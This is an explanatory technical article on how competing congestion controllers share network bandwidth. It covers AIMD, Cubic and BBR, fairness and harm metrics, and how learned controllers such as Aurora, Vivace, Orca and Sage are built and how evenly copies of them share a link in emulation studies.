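# Fair resource sharing among independently trained learning agents: the case of learned congestion control

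## How flows share a link, and how fairness is measured

In computer networking, congestion control determines how fast each sender puts data onto shared links. On the Internet, the senders make that decision. A laptop uploading a video and a phone on a call through the same home router each run their own program to choose a rate, and neither can see the other's. For decades engineers wrote these programs by hand. Some newer ones, called learned controllers, get their behaviour from training or from optimisation while they run. When several learned controllers share a link, separately built agents compete for one resource, and anyone who can observe the link can measure how much each one gets.

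### Links, queues and windows

A sender splits its data into packets, and a stream of packets from a sender to a receiver is a flow. The packets cross a chain of links joined by routers. The bottleneck is the link whose capacity limits the flows that cross it. If packets reach the bottleneck faster than it can transmit them, they queue in a memory called the buffer, and when the buffer is full, the router drops new arrivals. The receiver confirms the packets it gets by sending back small acknowledgements. The round-trip time (RTT) is the time from sending a packet to receiving its acknowledgement, and the base RTT is the RTT when all queues are empty.

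The bandwidth-delay product (BDP) is link capacity multiplied by base RTT, and it is the amount of data that fills the path without queueing. A path with a 100 Mbps bottleneck and a base RTT of 40 milliseconds has a BDP of 4 million bits, or 500 kilobytes, which is about 330 full-sized packets. A sender controls its rate mainly through its congestion window, the most unacknowledged data it allows in the network at once. One window of data gets through per round trip, so throughput is the window divided by the RTT.

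Suppose a single flow is the only one on this path. With a window of 250 kilobytes, it uses half the link's capacity, and with 500 kilobytes, it uses all 100 Mbps. At 750 kilobytes, its throughput is still 100 Mbps. The extra 250 kilobytes sit in the buffer and add 20 milliseconds to every round trip. If the buffer holds one BDP, packets begin to drop when the window passes 1,000 kilobytes.

A sender can therefore detect congestion in two ways. Delay starts to rise as soon as a queue forms, and loss follows when the buffer overflows. Jacobson (1988), in *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, built the Internet's first widely used scheme on loss. He reasoned that damage in transit accounted for under 1 per cent of packets on most paths, so a missing packet almost always meant a full buffer. Every existing network also already delivered that signal. *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet*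 traces the use of delay to TCP Vegas, which Brakmo and Peterson published in 1994 and which was controversial at the time.

### Why the senders decide, and what happens when they decide badly

A network could reserve capacity for each connection before it starts, as telephone networks did, and refuse new connections when full, but reserved capacity lies idle whenever its holder has nothing to send. The Internet's designers chose not to reserve capacity. In a network of this type, as Jain and Ramakrishnan (1998) describe it in *Congestion Avoidance in Computer Networks with a Connectionless Network Layer Part I*, a router has no record of the connections passing through it and can estimate demand only by watching traffic arrive, so control has to be distributed. They call congestion control "a social (network-wide) law" because the many users of a link may not have a common interest, unlike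 a sender and receiver agreeing on how fast the receiver can accept data.

Jacobson pointed out that a sender can infer from a dropped packet that total demand is too high, but gets no signal when it has less than its fair share, because the network doesn't track shares. If two flows each use half the link and one stops, its half stays unused until the remaining sender tries a higher rate. So every sender has to keep raising its rate to find the limit, and lower it on reaching that limit.

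Early senders backed off poorly. In October 1986 throughput between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32 kilobits per second to 40 bits per second. This was the first of a series of congestion collapses, in which the network is busy but delivers almost nothing. Much of the trouble came from the timers that determined when senders resent a packet. They allowed too little for variation in the RTT, so once load passed about 30 per cent, senders began to resend packets that were merely late. The duplicates lengthened the queues, which made more packets late. Jacobson published a trace of one connection that began by sending a full window at once. Only 35 per cent of the available bandwidth carried useful data, and some of the data crossed the link five times. His remedies included better timers and a gradual start, in which the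 window begins at one packet and doubles each round trip.

Congestion collapse can also occur without duplicate packets. *Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet* describes congested links that carry packets that a later router will drop. A sender that sends 10 Mbps over a path ending in a 1 Mbps link wastes 9 Mbps of upstream capacity that other flows could use, and it keeps doing so if it ignores the losses.

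### Why additive increase and multiplicative decrease even out the shares

After the gradual start, Jacobson's senders add one packet to the window per round trip and halve the window on a loss. Jacobson took the form of this rule from Jain's group after hearing Jain present it in 1987. Engineers call the rule AIMD, for additive increase, multiplicative decrease. It moves competing flows towards equal shares even though no sender has information about the others' shares.

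Suppose two flows fill a 100 Mbps link at 80 and 20 Mbps. Both lose packets and halve their rates, to 40 and 10. Both then increase their rates by the same amount each round trip, so each has gained 25 Mbps when the link is full again, at 65 and 35. The next cycle takes them to 32.5 and 17.5, then up to 57.5 and 42.5. The gap between them shrinks from 60 Mbps to 30, 15 and then 7.5 over three cycles, because halving both rates halves the gap and adding the same amount to both doesn't change it. In general, if each flow multiplies its rate by β on congestion, the gap after k cycles is β^k times the original gap.

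Other combinations don't bring the flows closer to equal shares. If the flows increased multiplicatively, they would go from 40 and 10 back to 80 and 20, and the ratio would stay at four to one. If they added and subtracted fixed amounts, the gap would stay at 60. Jain and Ramakrishnan worked through an example of fixed increases and decreases, with two users on a path whose best total window was 15.5 packets. The user who arrived first ended up alternating between 14 and 15 packets and the latecomer between 1 and 2, a throughput ratio of roughly ten to one. Multiplicative increase with subtractive decrease is worse, because the gap widens with each cycle. Jacobson also objected that multiplicative increase overshoots, because a network saturates easily and drains slowly.

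The argument assumes that both flows have the same RTT, follow the same rule and have the same losses, but none of these assumptions holds on real links.

A flow that adds one packet to its window per round trip speeds up faster when its round-trip time (RTT) is shorter. If one flow has an RTT of 20 milliseconds and another has 80, and both lose packets at the same moments, the first flow's window grows four times as fast and ends up four times as large. That flow also sends a full window four times as often, so its throughput is sixteen times as high. If the flows lose packets at different moments but lose the same fraction of their packets, the ratio is only four to one. *Making Congestion Control Algorithms Insensitive to Underlying Propagation Delays* (Illick, Roger and colleagues, 2026) treats this dependence on RTT as fundamental to how competing controllers divide bandwidth.

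Flows can also get unequal shares because their rules differ. If one flow cuts its rate to 0.7 of its former value and the other to 0.5, and both increase by equal steps, they settle at peaks of 62.5 and 37.5 Mbps. The first flow gets more because it cuts its rate less, though neither sender has done anything that looks greedy.

A full buffer drops whichever packet arrives next, regardless of which flow sent it. If two flows are at 80 and 20 and only the smaller one loses a packet, it falls to 10, and the two climb back to 85 and 15. Larger flows have more packets in the queue and so lose more on average, which helps even out the shares, but over short periods the split depends heavily on chance. Rounding can also keep the shares unequal. Jain and Ramakrishnan found that when windows were cut to 0.8 of their size and truncated to whole packets, two AIMD users got stuck in a cycle that peaked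 at 10 and 6.

### Cubic and BBR

The classic AIMD controller in TCP, the Internet's main protocol for reliable delivery, goes by the name Reno. Its weakness is speed. On a path with an RTT of 100 milliseconds, a Reno flow that halves from 1,000 packets needs 500 round trips, or 50 seconds, to climb back. Cubic, which Xu, Ha and colleagues, in *CUBIC for Fast and Long-Distance Networks*, specify, replaces the straight climb with a cubic curve in the time t since the last loss:

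W(t) = C · (t − K)³ + W_max

Here W_max is the window at which the last loss occurred, C is a constant (normally 0.4), and K is the time the curve takes to return to W_max. The window grows quickly at first, flattens out near W_max, and then accelerates again, probing for new capacity. After a loss, Cubic cuts the window to 0.7 of its size, a smaller cut than Reno's. The flow that lost packets at 1,000 drops to 700 and returns to 1,000 in about nine seconds, whatever its RTT. Because growth depends on elapsed time, flows with different RTTs end up with similar windows, and their throughputs differ only in inverse proportion to their RTTs. On paths with a small bandwidth-delay product or a short RTT, Cubic imitates Reno. It then adds only about 0.53 packets per round trip, which offsets the smaller cut and keeps its average window equal to Reno's. The smaller cut also slows convergence. Cubic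 is the default in Linux, Windows and Apple's systems.

BBR, which Google introduced in 2016, sets its sending rate from measurements of the network instead of waiting for the buffer to overflow. A BBR sender measures how fast the network has recently delivered its data and the lowest RTT of the last ten seconds, and multiplies the two to estimate the BDP (Cardwell, Swett and Beshay, 2026, *BBR Congestion Control*). It sends at about the estimated bandwidth and limits the data in flight to a small multiple of the estimated BDP. Periodically it sends a little faster to see whether delivery speeds up, then slower to drain any queue it has made. When its RTT estimate is out of date, it cuts its data in flight to half the estimated BDP for at least 200 milliseconds, so that the queue can empty and it can measure the base RTT. The current third version also backs off when more than 2 per cent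 of packets in a round trip are lost. This design helps where buffers are shallow and a loss-based sender overreacts to brief bursts, and where they are deep and such a sender fills them, which adds delay for everyone. BBR's fairness does not follow from the AIMD argument, so researchers have had to measure how it shares a link.

Neither controller went through a formal approval process before it spread. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the Internet's technical standards, published Cubic as a proposed standard in 2023, fifteen years after the research paper and long after Linux had adopted it. The IETF's *Congestion Control Working Group (ccwg)* page still listed BBR as a working draft in July 2026, when all of Google's sites had been using its third version for at least several months. Whoever runs a server chooses its controller, so it is important to have an agreed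 way to tell whether a controller shares acceptably. The field is still divided on how to do this.

### Measures of equality

The simplest measure is the goodput ratio, the smaller of two flows' goodputs divided by the larger. Goodput is the rate at which new data reaches the receiving application, not counting resent copies. The ratio lies between 0 and 1, and is 0.54 for a 65 to 35 split and 0.11 for a 90 to 10 split. Some studies instead divide a particular controller's goodput by the other flow's, so a value above 1 means that controller got the larger share.

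For more than two flows the usual choice is Jain's index. If the n flows have throughputs x₁ to xₙ, then

J = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)² / (n · (x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²))

The index J is 1 when all shares are equal and 1/n when one flow has everything. For two flows with shares of 65 and 35, the numerator is 10,000 and the denominator is 2 × (4,225 + 1,225) = 10,900, so J is 0.92. For shares of 90 and 10, it is 10,000 / 16,400, or 0.61. The index stays high under fairly lopsided splits, and with many flows it can stay high even when one flow gets nothing. If nine of ten flows share a link equally and the tenth gets nothing, J is 0.90, close to its value for the 65/35 split.

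In its plain form, Jain's index also ignores how much each flow can use. Suppose three flows share 100 Mbps and one of them, a video call, has only 10 Mbps to send. Giving the other two 45 Mbps each harms nobody, yet J is 0.80. Max-min fairness takes these limits into account. An allocation is max-min fair if no flow's rate can rise without lowering that of another flow whose rate is already equal or smaller. One can construct it by raising all rates together, fixing each flow's rate when it has all it can use or meets a full link, and continuing with the rest. This produces the allocation of 10, 45 and 45, which is therefore max-min fair even though its J is well below 1.

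Proportional fairness chooses the allocation that maximises the sum of the logarithms of the rates. Moving from it to any other feasible allocation changes the flows' rates by percentages that sum to zero or less. On one link with identical flows, it gives equal shares, as max-min does. The two can differ when some flows cross more links than others. For example, a long flow might cross two 100 Mbps links in a row, with one short flow on each link. Max-min gives all three flows 50 Mbps. Proportional fairness gives the long flow 33 Mbps and each short flow 67 Mbps, because every megabit the long flow sends uses capacity on both links. This raises total throughput from 150 to 167 Mbps. Which allocation is fairer depends on whether one thinks a flow should get a lower rate for using capacity on more links, and that question has no technical answer.

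All of these measures compare flows, but one person can have many flows. If every flow gets an exactly equal share, someone who opens nine connections while a neighbour opens one will get 90 per cent of the link.

### Friendliness and harm

Designers have often asked new controllers only to be friendly to existing ones, which is a weaker requirement than equality. A controller is friendly if it takes no more than a competing Cubic flow gets. A friendly split can be very unequal, as when the new controller takes 10 Mbps and leaves 90 Mbps for Cubic. The idea dates from when Reno was the incumbent. One early version limited a sender's rate to packet size / (RTT × √p), where p is the fraction of packets lost, because Reno would achieve roughly that rate. With 1,500-byte packets, an RTT of 100 milliseconds and 1 per cent loss, the limit is 1.2 Mbps however fast the link is. Ware, Mukerjee and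 colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Jain's Fairness Index*, call this approach mimicry and object that it forces every new controller to inherit the old one's defects.

Another complaint about fairness indices is that they ignore which flow gets the smaller share. If an established flow and a newcomer split 100 Mbps 90 to 10, Jain's index (J) is 0.61 regardless of which one gets 90. But when the newcomer gets 10, the small share goes to the person who chose to run it, whereas when the established flow gets 10, someone who changed nothing has lost most of their bandwidth.

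Ware and colleagues propose measuring harm instead, which is the fraction of its solo performance that a flow loses because another flow is present. For quantities where more is better, harm is (x − y) / x, where x is the value when the flow runs alone and y is the value when it shares the link. In their example, a video call gets 15 Mbps alone and 10 Mbps when a flatmate starts a large download, a throughput harm of 0.33. For quantities where less is better, such as delay, the formula is (y − x) / y, so a rise in the call's latency from 40 to 50 milliseconds is a harm of 0.2. An index of equal division cannot measure this second loss, because an equal share of delay is not a goal. Harm also accounts for demand, so a flow that uses only a tenth of the link suffers none when a newcomer takes the rest.

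Some harm is unavoidable when two flows that could each fill a link have to share it. *Beyond Jain's Fairness Index* therefore proposes that a new controller is acceptable if it harms existing flows no more than they already harm one another. This is hard to turn into a test. If the limit is the worst harm that any existing traffic causes, every new controller may do as much harm as one rare pathological case. If the limit is the harm that the same kind of traffic would do under the old controller, then short transfers that now get a quarter of the link when competing with long ones would never be allowed more. The authors lean towards a compromise, in which a new flow may harm an existing one as much as either would harm the other if the new flow used the old controller. They leave open how widely used a controller must be before its flows are protected in this way.

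Raw harm varies with the number of flows even when they share the link equally. Existing flows should each lose 25 per cent of their throughput when one newcomer joins three flows, and 33 per cent when one joins two. Ware, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions*, subtract the loss that equal sharing would cause and call the remainder relative harm. Zero then means an equal split, and a positive value means that the newcomers took more. They show two measured contests between three BBR flows and one Cubic flow. Both had a Jain's index of 0.8, but relative harm to Cubic was −0.2 in one and +0.2 in the other. If Cubic alone would have filled the link, its share was about 45 per cent in the first contest and 5 per cent in the second, compared with an equal share of 25 per cent.

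The table applies the measures to one established Cubic flow, which reaches 100 Mbps alone, and one newcomer.

| Cubic / newcomer (Mbps) | Goodput ratio | Jain's index | Newcomer friendly? | Harm to Cubic | Relative harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes | 0.50 | 0 |
| 65 / 35 | 0.54 | 0.92 | yes | 0.35 | −0.15 |
| 35 / 65 | 0.54 | 0.92 | no | 0.65 | +0.15 |
| 90 / 10 | 0.11 | 0.61 | yes | 0.10 | −0.40 |
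| 10 / 90 | 0.11 | 0.61 | no | 0.90 | +0.40 |

All of these numbers depend on when the experimenter starts and stops measuring. The AIMD flows above would score 0.74 on Jain's index at their first peak and 0.98 two cycles later. Ware and colleagues note that recent evaluations have run for between ten seconds and ten minutes, and different controllers can take a long time to settle when they compete. Most Internet flows finish before they settle. *Slowdown as a Metric for Congestion Control Fairness* focuses on how soon a transfer finishes, because users typically care about that and equal rates do not make finishing times equitable. It measures each transfer's slowdown, a normalised completion time, and considers sharing fair when no flow prolongs another unnecessarily.

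The IETF has moved towards using harm as its criterion, but has not set a threshold. The question in its current guidance, *Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms* (Duke and Fairhurst), is whether a proposed controller could do more harm to flows on the same bottleneck than the standard ones do. Harm includes added delay and loss as well as lost capacity. The guidance does not require strict friendliness to Reno or Cubic. Designers must assess whether their controller could starve other flows, but the community judges case by case how much lesser harm is tolerable.

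## How a learned controller chooses its sending rate

A reviewer can work out much of Cubic's behaviour from its formula, but a learned controller has no such formula for its response to congestion. Its designers choose what it measures, how far it may change the rate and which outcomes score well. Training, or trial and error on the live connection, then determines how it responds. Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025) point out in *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control* that when the result is a neural network, outsiders can look for patterns in its behaviour and suggest plausible explanations, but they cannot read the rule itself.

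Aurora is small enough that we can trace how it makes a single decision. Jay, Rotman and colleagues described it in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control* (2019). They built it with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts itself to increase its total reward. The resulting rule, which maps observations to actions, is called a policy.

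### One decision in Aurora

Aurora divides time into short monitor intervals and keeps the sending rate constant within each. From the acknowledgements for an interval's packets it computes three statistics:

- The latency gradient is the speed at which delay rose or fell during the interval.
- The latency ratio is the interval's mean latency divided by the lowest mean of any interval so far in the connection.
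- The send ratio is the number of packets sent divided by the number acknowledged. It is 1 when every packet arrives and 1.1 when one in eleven goes missing.

Jay and colleagues deliberately left out absolute values. A delay of 100 milliseconds is normal on a path between continents but indicates a long queue on a path across town. A latency ratio of 1 indicates an empty queue on either path, provided the sender has at some point measured that path without a queue.

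A neural network with two hidden layers of 32 and 16 units takes in the statistics from the last ten intervals, 30 numbers in all. This history lets the policy respond to trends. In training, a policy with two intervals of history eventually did about as well as one with ten, but a policy with one interval did not catch up in the time allowed.

The network's output is one number, a, which sets the next rate:

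x_new = x_old × (1 + 0.025a) if a ≥ 0

x_new = x_old / (1 − 0.025a) if a < 0

*Fair-Aurora* (Mbrice and Liu, 2026) rebuilds the controller with *a* ranging from −1 to 1. The rate can then change by at most 2.5 per cent per interval, so it takes at least about 28 intervals to double. Because the controller lowers the rate by division, an interval at *a* = −1 exactly reverses a preceding interval at *a* = 1.

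Suppose an Aurora flow is alone on a link that carries 500 packets per second, or 6 Mbps, with a base RTT of 100 milliseconds. It is sending 400 packets per second. Delay is steady, the queue is empty and nothing is lost, so the latest statistics are 0, 1 and 1. If the network's output is a = 0.8, the new rate is 400 × 1.02, or 408 packets per second.

During training, a reward follows each such step:

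reward = 10 × throughput − 1000 × latency − 2000 × loss

Throughput is in packets per second, latency is in seconds, and loss is the fraction of packets not acknowledged. Raising the rate from 400 to 408 packets per second increases the reward from 4,000 − 100 = 3,900 to 4,080 − 100 = 3,980.

Suppose the flow has increased its rate to 550 packets per second and filled a buffer of 50 packets. The link still delivers only 500 packets per second, latency has doubled to 200 milliseconds, and one packet in eleven is lost. The statistics are 0, 2 and 1.1, and the reward is 5,000 − 200 − 182 = 4,618. An output of a = −1 cuts the rate to 537, which lowers the loss and raises the reward to 4,664. The maximum reward on this link is 4,900, at exactly 500 packets per second with no queue.

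With these weights, ten extra packets per second add 100 points to the reward, while 100 milliseconds of delay or 5 per cent loss subtracts 100. No term refers to other flows. If two flows had 250 packets per second each and one took 50 from the other, it would gain 500 points, and it would lose only 200 if doing so added 100 milliseconds of delay and 5 per cent loss. The rate rule doesn't correct for this either. Both of its branches are multiplicative, so two flows that always chose the same a would keep the same ratio between their rates.

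### What training fixes in place

Jay and colleagues trained Aurora in a simulator that drew a new link at random for each run. Capacity ranged from 100 to 500 packets per second, latency from 50 to 500 milliseconds, the buffer from 2 to 2,981 packets and random loss from 0 to 5 per cent. The sender's starting rate was between 30 and 150 per cent of the link's capacity. Every run had only one sender, and they left fairness as an open problem.

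The policy maximises discounted future reward, not just the reward from the next interval. Later rewards matter because sending faster raises throughput at once, while the queue and the losses come later. With the chosen discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 intervals away still counts for 37 per cent of its value. When the factor was 0, so that only the immediate reward counted, training produced no useful policy.

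The neural network's weights stay fixed after training, so a deployed Aurora sender computes no reward and learns nothing from its connection. Its behaviour on an unfamiliar network therefore depends on how well the three statistics carry over. In 2019, a policy trained on links of 1.2 to 6 Mbps still filled links of up to 128 Mbps, but it performed badly at a latency of 1 millisecond, where packet processing on real machines added about a millisecond of noise that the simulator had not included.

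### Vivace: searching while the connection runs

Vivace has no training phase. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2018), in *PCC Vivace*, gave it a utility function, which scores each monitor interval, and a procedure that searches for a higher score during the connection:

u = x^0.9 − 900 · x · d(RTT)/dT − 11.35 · x · L

Here x is the sending rate in Mbps, d(RTT)/dT is how fast the RTT is rising, and L is the fraction of packets lost. The weights were calculated. In theory, a weight of 900 is enough to keep the queue empty with up to 1,000 senders on a 1,000 Mbps link, and a weight of 11.35 lets a sender hold its rate under random loss of up to 5 per cent.

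To decide whether to raise or lower its rate, a Vivace sender tries a rate 5 per cent above the current one for one interval and 5 per cent below it for another, then compares the scores. At 50 Mbps on an otherwise idle 100 Mbps link, the trials are at 52.5 and 47.5 Mbps. Neither causes delay or loss, so the scores are 35.33 and 32.29. Dividing the difference by the 5 Mbps between the trials gives a slope of 0.61, so the sender raises its rate by 0.61 Mbps. If the next trials keep favouring the same direction, it multiplies the slope by 2, then 3, 5 and 7, so that the rate changes in larger steps.

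At 100 Mbps, a trial at 105 Mbps lengthens the queue by 50 milliseconds every second. This subtracts 900 × 105 × 0.05 = 4,725 points, while the throughput term adds 66. A slope this steep would send the rate to zero, so Vivace limits its first change in a new direction to 5 per cent of the current rate.

The formula uses the change in delay instead of the delay itself because a score based on absolute delay would punish a sender for slowing down while its rate is still too high. If a sender running at twice the link's capacity slows slightly, the queue keeps growing and the sender measures a longer delay than before. But the queue grows more slowly, so the gradient falls within a single interval.

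Dong and colleagues proved that, over time, a Vivace sender achieves at least as much utility as it would have with the best single fixed rate chosen in hindsight, even if network conditions change in the worst possible way. On a link whose capacity keeps changing, however, even the best fixed rate may perform poorly, and the value of the guarantee depends on how quickly the search adapts. Vivace assumes nothing about the network, so it cannot exploit regularities that Aurora can learn in training, but Aurora may choose poor rates on a network unlike those it trained on.

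More recent work keeps Vivace's search but changes the utility function. *Unleashing Automated Congestion Control Customization in the Wild* (2025) turns the exponent and the weights into settings that a cloud service adjusts from accumulated data. If the cloud fails, each sender keeps using its last settings. *Utility Function is All You Need* (2026) has a language model write a new utility function for each network scenario. Both papers start from evidence that one fixed function does not suit every network. Under either approach, two senders on one link could be trying to maximize different functions.

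### Orca and Sage: building on older controllers

Orca (2020) runs a learned policy on top of an ordinary controller, by default Cubic. Cubic adjusts the congestion window with each acknowledgement, and the policy makes a coarser adjustment to the same window at every monitor interval. The policy's reward is based on power, which is throughput divided by delay, so a smaller window can earn more reward when Cubic would otherwise fill the buffer.

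Orca's designers expected it to inherit some of Cubic's fairness. In *Towards Fair and Efficient Learning-based Congestion Control*, Liao, Tian and colleagues (2024) doubt that it does so reliably. AIMD evens out the shares only if every flow cuts its rate after a loss, and Orca's learned part may suppress that response. The policy also relies on the lowest RTT and highest bandwidth the flow has measured so far, and a flow that joins a busy link may never measure either correctly.

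Sage learned only from recordings of older controllers and sent no packets during training. Yen, Abbasloo and Chao (2023), in *Computers Can Learn from the Heuristic Designs and Master Internet Congestion Control*, ran 13 controllers from the Linux kernel, including Cubic, Vegas and the second version of BBR, in more than 1,000 emulated networks and recorded over 60 million data points. Each data point contains 69 numbers describing the state of the connection, covering delay, throughput and loss over three timescales, along with the controller's action (the new window divided by the old one) and a reward.

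The recordings were worth combining because no single controller did well at everything. Yen and colleagues counted a controller as winning a scenario if it scored within 10 per cent of the best score. Vegas, which responds to delay, won 39 per cent of the single-flow scenarios but under 1 per cent of those that tested how evenly a controller shared bandwidth with Cubic. Cubic won 17 per cent of the single-flow scenarios and 67 per cent of the sharing scenarios.

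Sage's training estimates the long-run reward of each recorded action and gives more weight to those that do better than the current policy's choice. Sage can therefore learn from bad decisions too, and it tends to avoid actions that the recordings don't contain. Yen and colleagues also trained several controllers purely by imitation and found that they did poorly, partly because a controller's own actions soon lead it into states that aren't in the recordings.

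Sage has two rewards. On an otherwise empty link the reward is a version of power with a deduction for loss. When a Cubic flow is present, it is

R = e^(−8(x − 1)²)

where x is the flow's delivery rate divided by its fair share. The reward is 1 at exactly the fair share, 0.14 at half or one and a half times that share, and almost nothing at double. Unlike Aurora's reward, this one does refer to other flows. Yen and colleagues could compute it because they controlled the emulated links and knew what the fair share was. A sender on the Internet doesn't know, so its policy has to act on what the 69 numbers reveal. Astraea, a later design, also puts fairness into the reward but trains several learned flows together.

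Two hybrids from 2025 give existing controllers a larger role during the connection. Every 10 milliseconds, Mutant (Pappone, Sacco and Esposito, 2025) chooses which of six kernel controllers to run. When it switches, it saves the outgoing controller's internal state, and the incoming one starts from the current window. It chooses based on recent network measurements and the reward each controller has earned in similar conditions, and gives some weight to trying controllers it has less data on. Mutant performed worse with larger pools of controllers because it spent too long exploring. ORC pairs an online learner with BBR. Learning on a live connection requires experiments, some of which will go badly. According to Mazilu and colleagues, BBR's role is to prevent experiments that would make the flow perform worse than it would with BBR alone.

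### What a flow gains when it is alone

Jay and colleagues tested Aurora on a link that switched between 20 and 40 Mbps every five seconds. Mbrice and Liu repeated the test in 2026 and found that Aurora used 93.8 per cent of the available capacity and Cubic 65.5 per cent. Aurora averaged 26.3 Mbps and Cubic 18.4 Mbps, close to the original results. This confirms that the training method works, but only on a 25-second trace in a simplified simulator where nothing but the link's capacity changes.

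The other early argument for learning was that it could handle random loss. Wireless links drop packets for reasons unrelated to congestion, and Cubic cuts its window each time. A trained policy can tell random loss from congestion loss because only congestion loss grows when the sender speeds up. In 2018 Dong and colleagues measured Vivace at more than 90 Mbps on a 100 Mbps link with up to 3 per cent random loss, many times Cubic's throughput.

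In another test, capacity, RTT and random loss varied together, and Vivace's median throughput was about 15 times Cubic's. Mazilu and colleagues later separated these conditions and found that Vivace's advantage depended on which of them varied. In their first test, which added no random loss, a single flow ran for 300 seconds. Every ten seconds the bottleneck changed to a new capacity between 1 and 100 Mbps and a new base RTT between 20 and 200 milliseconds. Over 50 runs, Cubic did best, with the third version of BBR slightly behind. Vivace did much worse than either, Astraea achieved less than half of the optimum, and Sage came last.

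Much of the trouble came from relying on the lowest RTT recorded so far. If a path's base RTT jumps from 20 to 100 milliseconds, a controller that compares current delay with the old minimum gets a ratio of 5, the same as it would get from a very long queue, and slows down even though the link is empty. Orca's rate collapsed at one such jump. Astraea, Orca and Sage had all trained without changes in base RTT. Mazilu and colleagues left Aurora out to keep their plots legible, but its latency ratio has the same weakness by construction. Vivace was slow for a different reason. Its monitor interval lasts one RTT, so each trial takes longer on a path with a longer RTT.

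In their second test, Mazilu and colleagues held the base RTT at 100 milliseconds and varied capacity and random loss, with loss between 0 and 5 per cent. Cubic's rate stayed low throughout. BBR's rate collapsed because average loss exceeded the 2 per cent at which its third version backs off. Orca, Sage and Astraea withstood the losses and did slightly better than in the first test. Vivace, the only one of the four without a trained network, did better than all three.

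## What happens when copies of one learned controller meet

In both of those tests, each flow had the link to itself. The simplest competition is between two copies of the same controller, since neither follows a more aggressive rule. Two AIMD flows with the same RTT and the same losses move towards equal shares, but two copies of a trained policy may not. If one flow started earlier, measured an emptier queue or reached a higher rate, the two networks receive different inputs and choose different actions, even though their weights are identical. For most learned controllers, nothing in the training ensures that those actions bring the shares closer together.

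### The Sussex experiments

The broadest measurements come from a 2025 study by Mazilu and colleagues at the University of Sussex, which ran for 404 hours and covered 6,270 flows of Orca, Sage, Astraea, Vivace, Cubic and the third version of BBR (BBRv3). They used Mininet, which emulates a network inside one Linux computer. Real operating-system code sends real packets, while software adds the propagation delay and limits the rate at the bottleneck. This is more realistic than a simulator, and other researchers can repeat the tests under the same conditions, which isn't possible on the open Internet. The bottleneck buffer dropped new packets whenever it was full, so nothing in the network evened out the flows' shares of the bandwidth.

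The tests of Orca, Sage and Astraea used the trained models that their designers had released. Sage came only with an old, precompiled kernel, so it had to run in a virtual machine. The other controllers behaved the same in the virtual machine as they did directly on the hardware, so it probably did not affect Sage's results.

In the basic experiment, two flows share a 100 Mbps link. The first runs for 2,000 base RTTs, and the second joins after 500. Mazilu and colleagues compared the flows' goodput over the last 500 base RTTs, so the second flow had 1,000 to gain a share of the link before measurement began. On a 20-millisecond path, the second flow joins 10 seconds into a 40-second run, and on a 200-millisecond path every period is ten times as long. They ran each experiment five times, with buffers of 0.2, 1 and 4 BDP. Buffer size determines how much delay can build up before packets are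 lost.

### Equal round-trip times

The table describes how evenly two copies split the link when both had the same base RTT, which ranged from 20 to 200 milliseconds.

| Controller | 0.2 BDP buffer | 1 BDP buffer | 4 BDP buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | less even than Cubic | goodput ratio below 0.5 | more even than Cubic at some RTTs only |
| Sage | uneven at several RTTs, varies between runs | even | even |
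| Vivace | fairly even | fairly even | fairly even |
| Cubic | even | even | less even |
| BBRv3 | even | even | very uneven |

With a buffer of 1 BDP, one of two Orca flows consistently got more than twice as much bandwidth as the other. At a base RTT of 80 milliseconds, the two congestion windows fluctuated around an unequal split with no trend towards an equal one, so more time would probably not have helped. With a 4 BDP buffer at the same RTT, two Orca flows split the link almost evenly and kept the queue shorter than Cubic did. How well the same policy shared the link therefore depended on the buffer size, which a sender has no direct way to find out.

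These results are evidence against the designers' expectation that Orca would inherit Cubic's fairness. Liao and colleagues had rated Orca as fair but unstable, crediting its fairness to Cubic. The Sussex tests covered many more conditions, and their results matched the group's earlier findings on different hardware. When Mazilu and colleagues fixed the RTT at 40 milliseconds and varied the link's capacity, Orca flows again shared the link less evenly than Cubic flows with the two smaller buffers. In another test, four flows joined a 200-millisecond path at 25-second intervals, and some of the Orca flows ended up with almost no bandwidth.

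Total throughput can hide such a split. In the same test at 20 milliseconds, every controller used most of the link's capacity, although Orca used slightly less than the others with the smallest buffer.

Sage shared well wherever the older controllers in its recordings did. Its main failure was with the 0.2 BDP buffer, smaller than any in its training. It could also take longer to reach an equal split than most transfers last. At 80 milliseconds with a 1 BDP buffer, two Sage flows reached an equal split 110 seconds into a 160-second run, about 70 seconds after the second flow joined.

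Dong and colleagues proved that any number of senders with the same Vivace utility function converge to equal rates on a single bottleneck. With the published settings, Vivace works much like AIMD. Suppose two copies fill a 100 Mbps link at 80 and 20 Mbps. When a trial at a higher rate lengthens the queue, each flow makes the largest first cut that Vivace permits, 5 per cent of its rate, which is 4 Mbps for the larger flow and 1 Mbps for the smaller. Once there is spare capacity, the slope of the throughput term sets the increases, which are about 0.58 Mbps for the larger flow and 0.67 Mbps for the smaller. The gap narrows because the cuts are proportional to the flows' rates while the increases are nearly equal.

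In practice, Vivace copies shared slow links unevenly, and the results varied widely between runs. Mazilu and colleagues suspect that the trials become too noisy at low rates. At 10 Mbps and 40 milliseconds, for example, a monitor interval contains about 33 packets, so a trial at a 5 per cent higher rate sends fewer than two extra packets.

The hand-designed controllers had trouble with deep buffers. Cubic takes longer to fill a 4 BDP buffer, so losses are rarer, and the gap between two Cubic flows narrows only when they lose packets. BBRv3 had trouble because of when the second flow joined.

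### Training without competitors

Liao and colleagues note that earlier training environments, including Aurora's single-sender simulator, gave information about only one flow, so designers could not reward a policy for how several flows shared bandwidth. Jay and colleagues acknowledge that Aurora was quite likely to behave unfairly in some situations, because they had not optimised for the network as a whole or analysed what happens when several senders each maximise their own reward.

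A policy trained alone learns relationships between sending rate, throughput and delay that no longer hold when it competes with other flows. When a lone sender has filled the buffer, it can slow down to the link's capacity and stop the queue growing without losing throughput. If it makes the same cut next to another flow, that flow may take the freed capacity and keep the queue full, so the first sender loses throughput without reducing its delay. Single-sender training never includes this outcome, so the policy's response to it depends on how the neural network happens to generalise.

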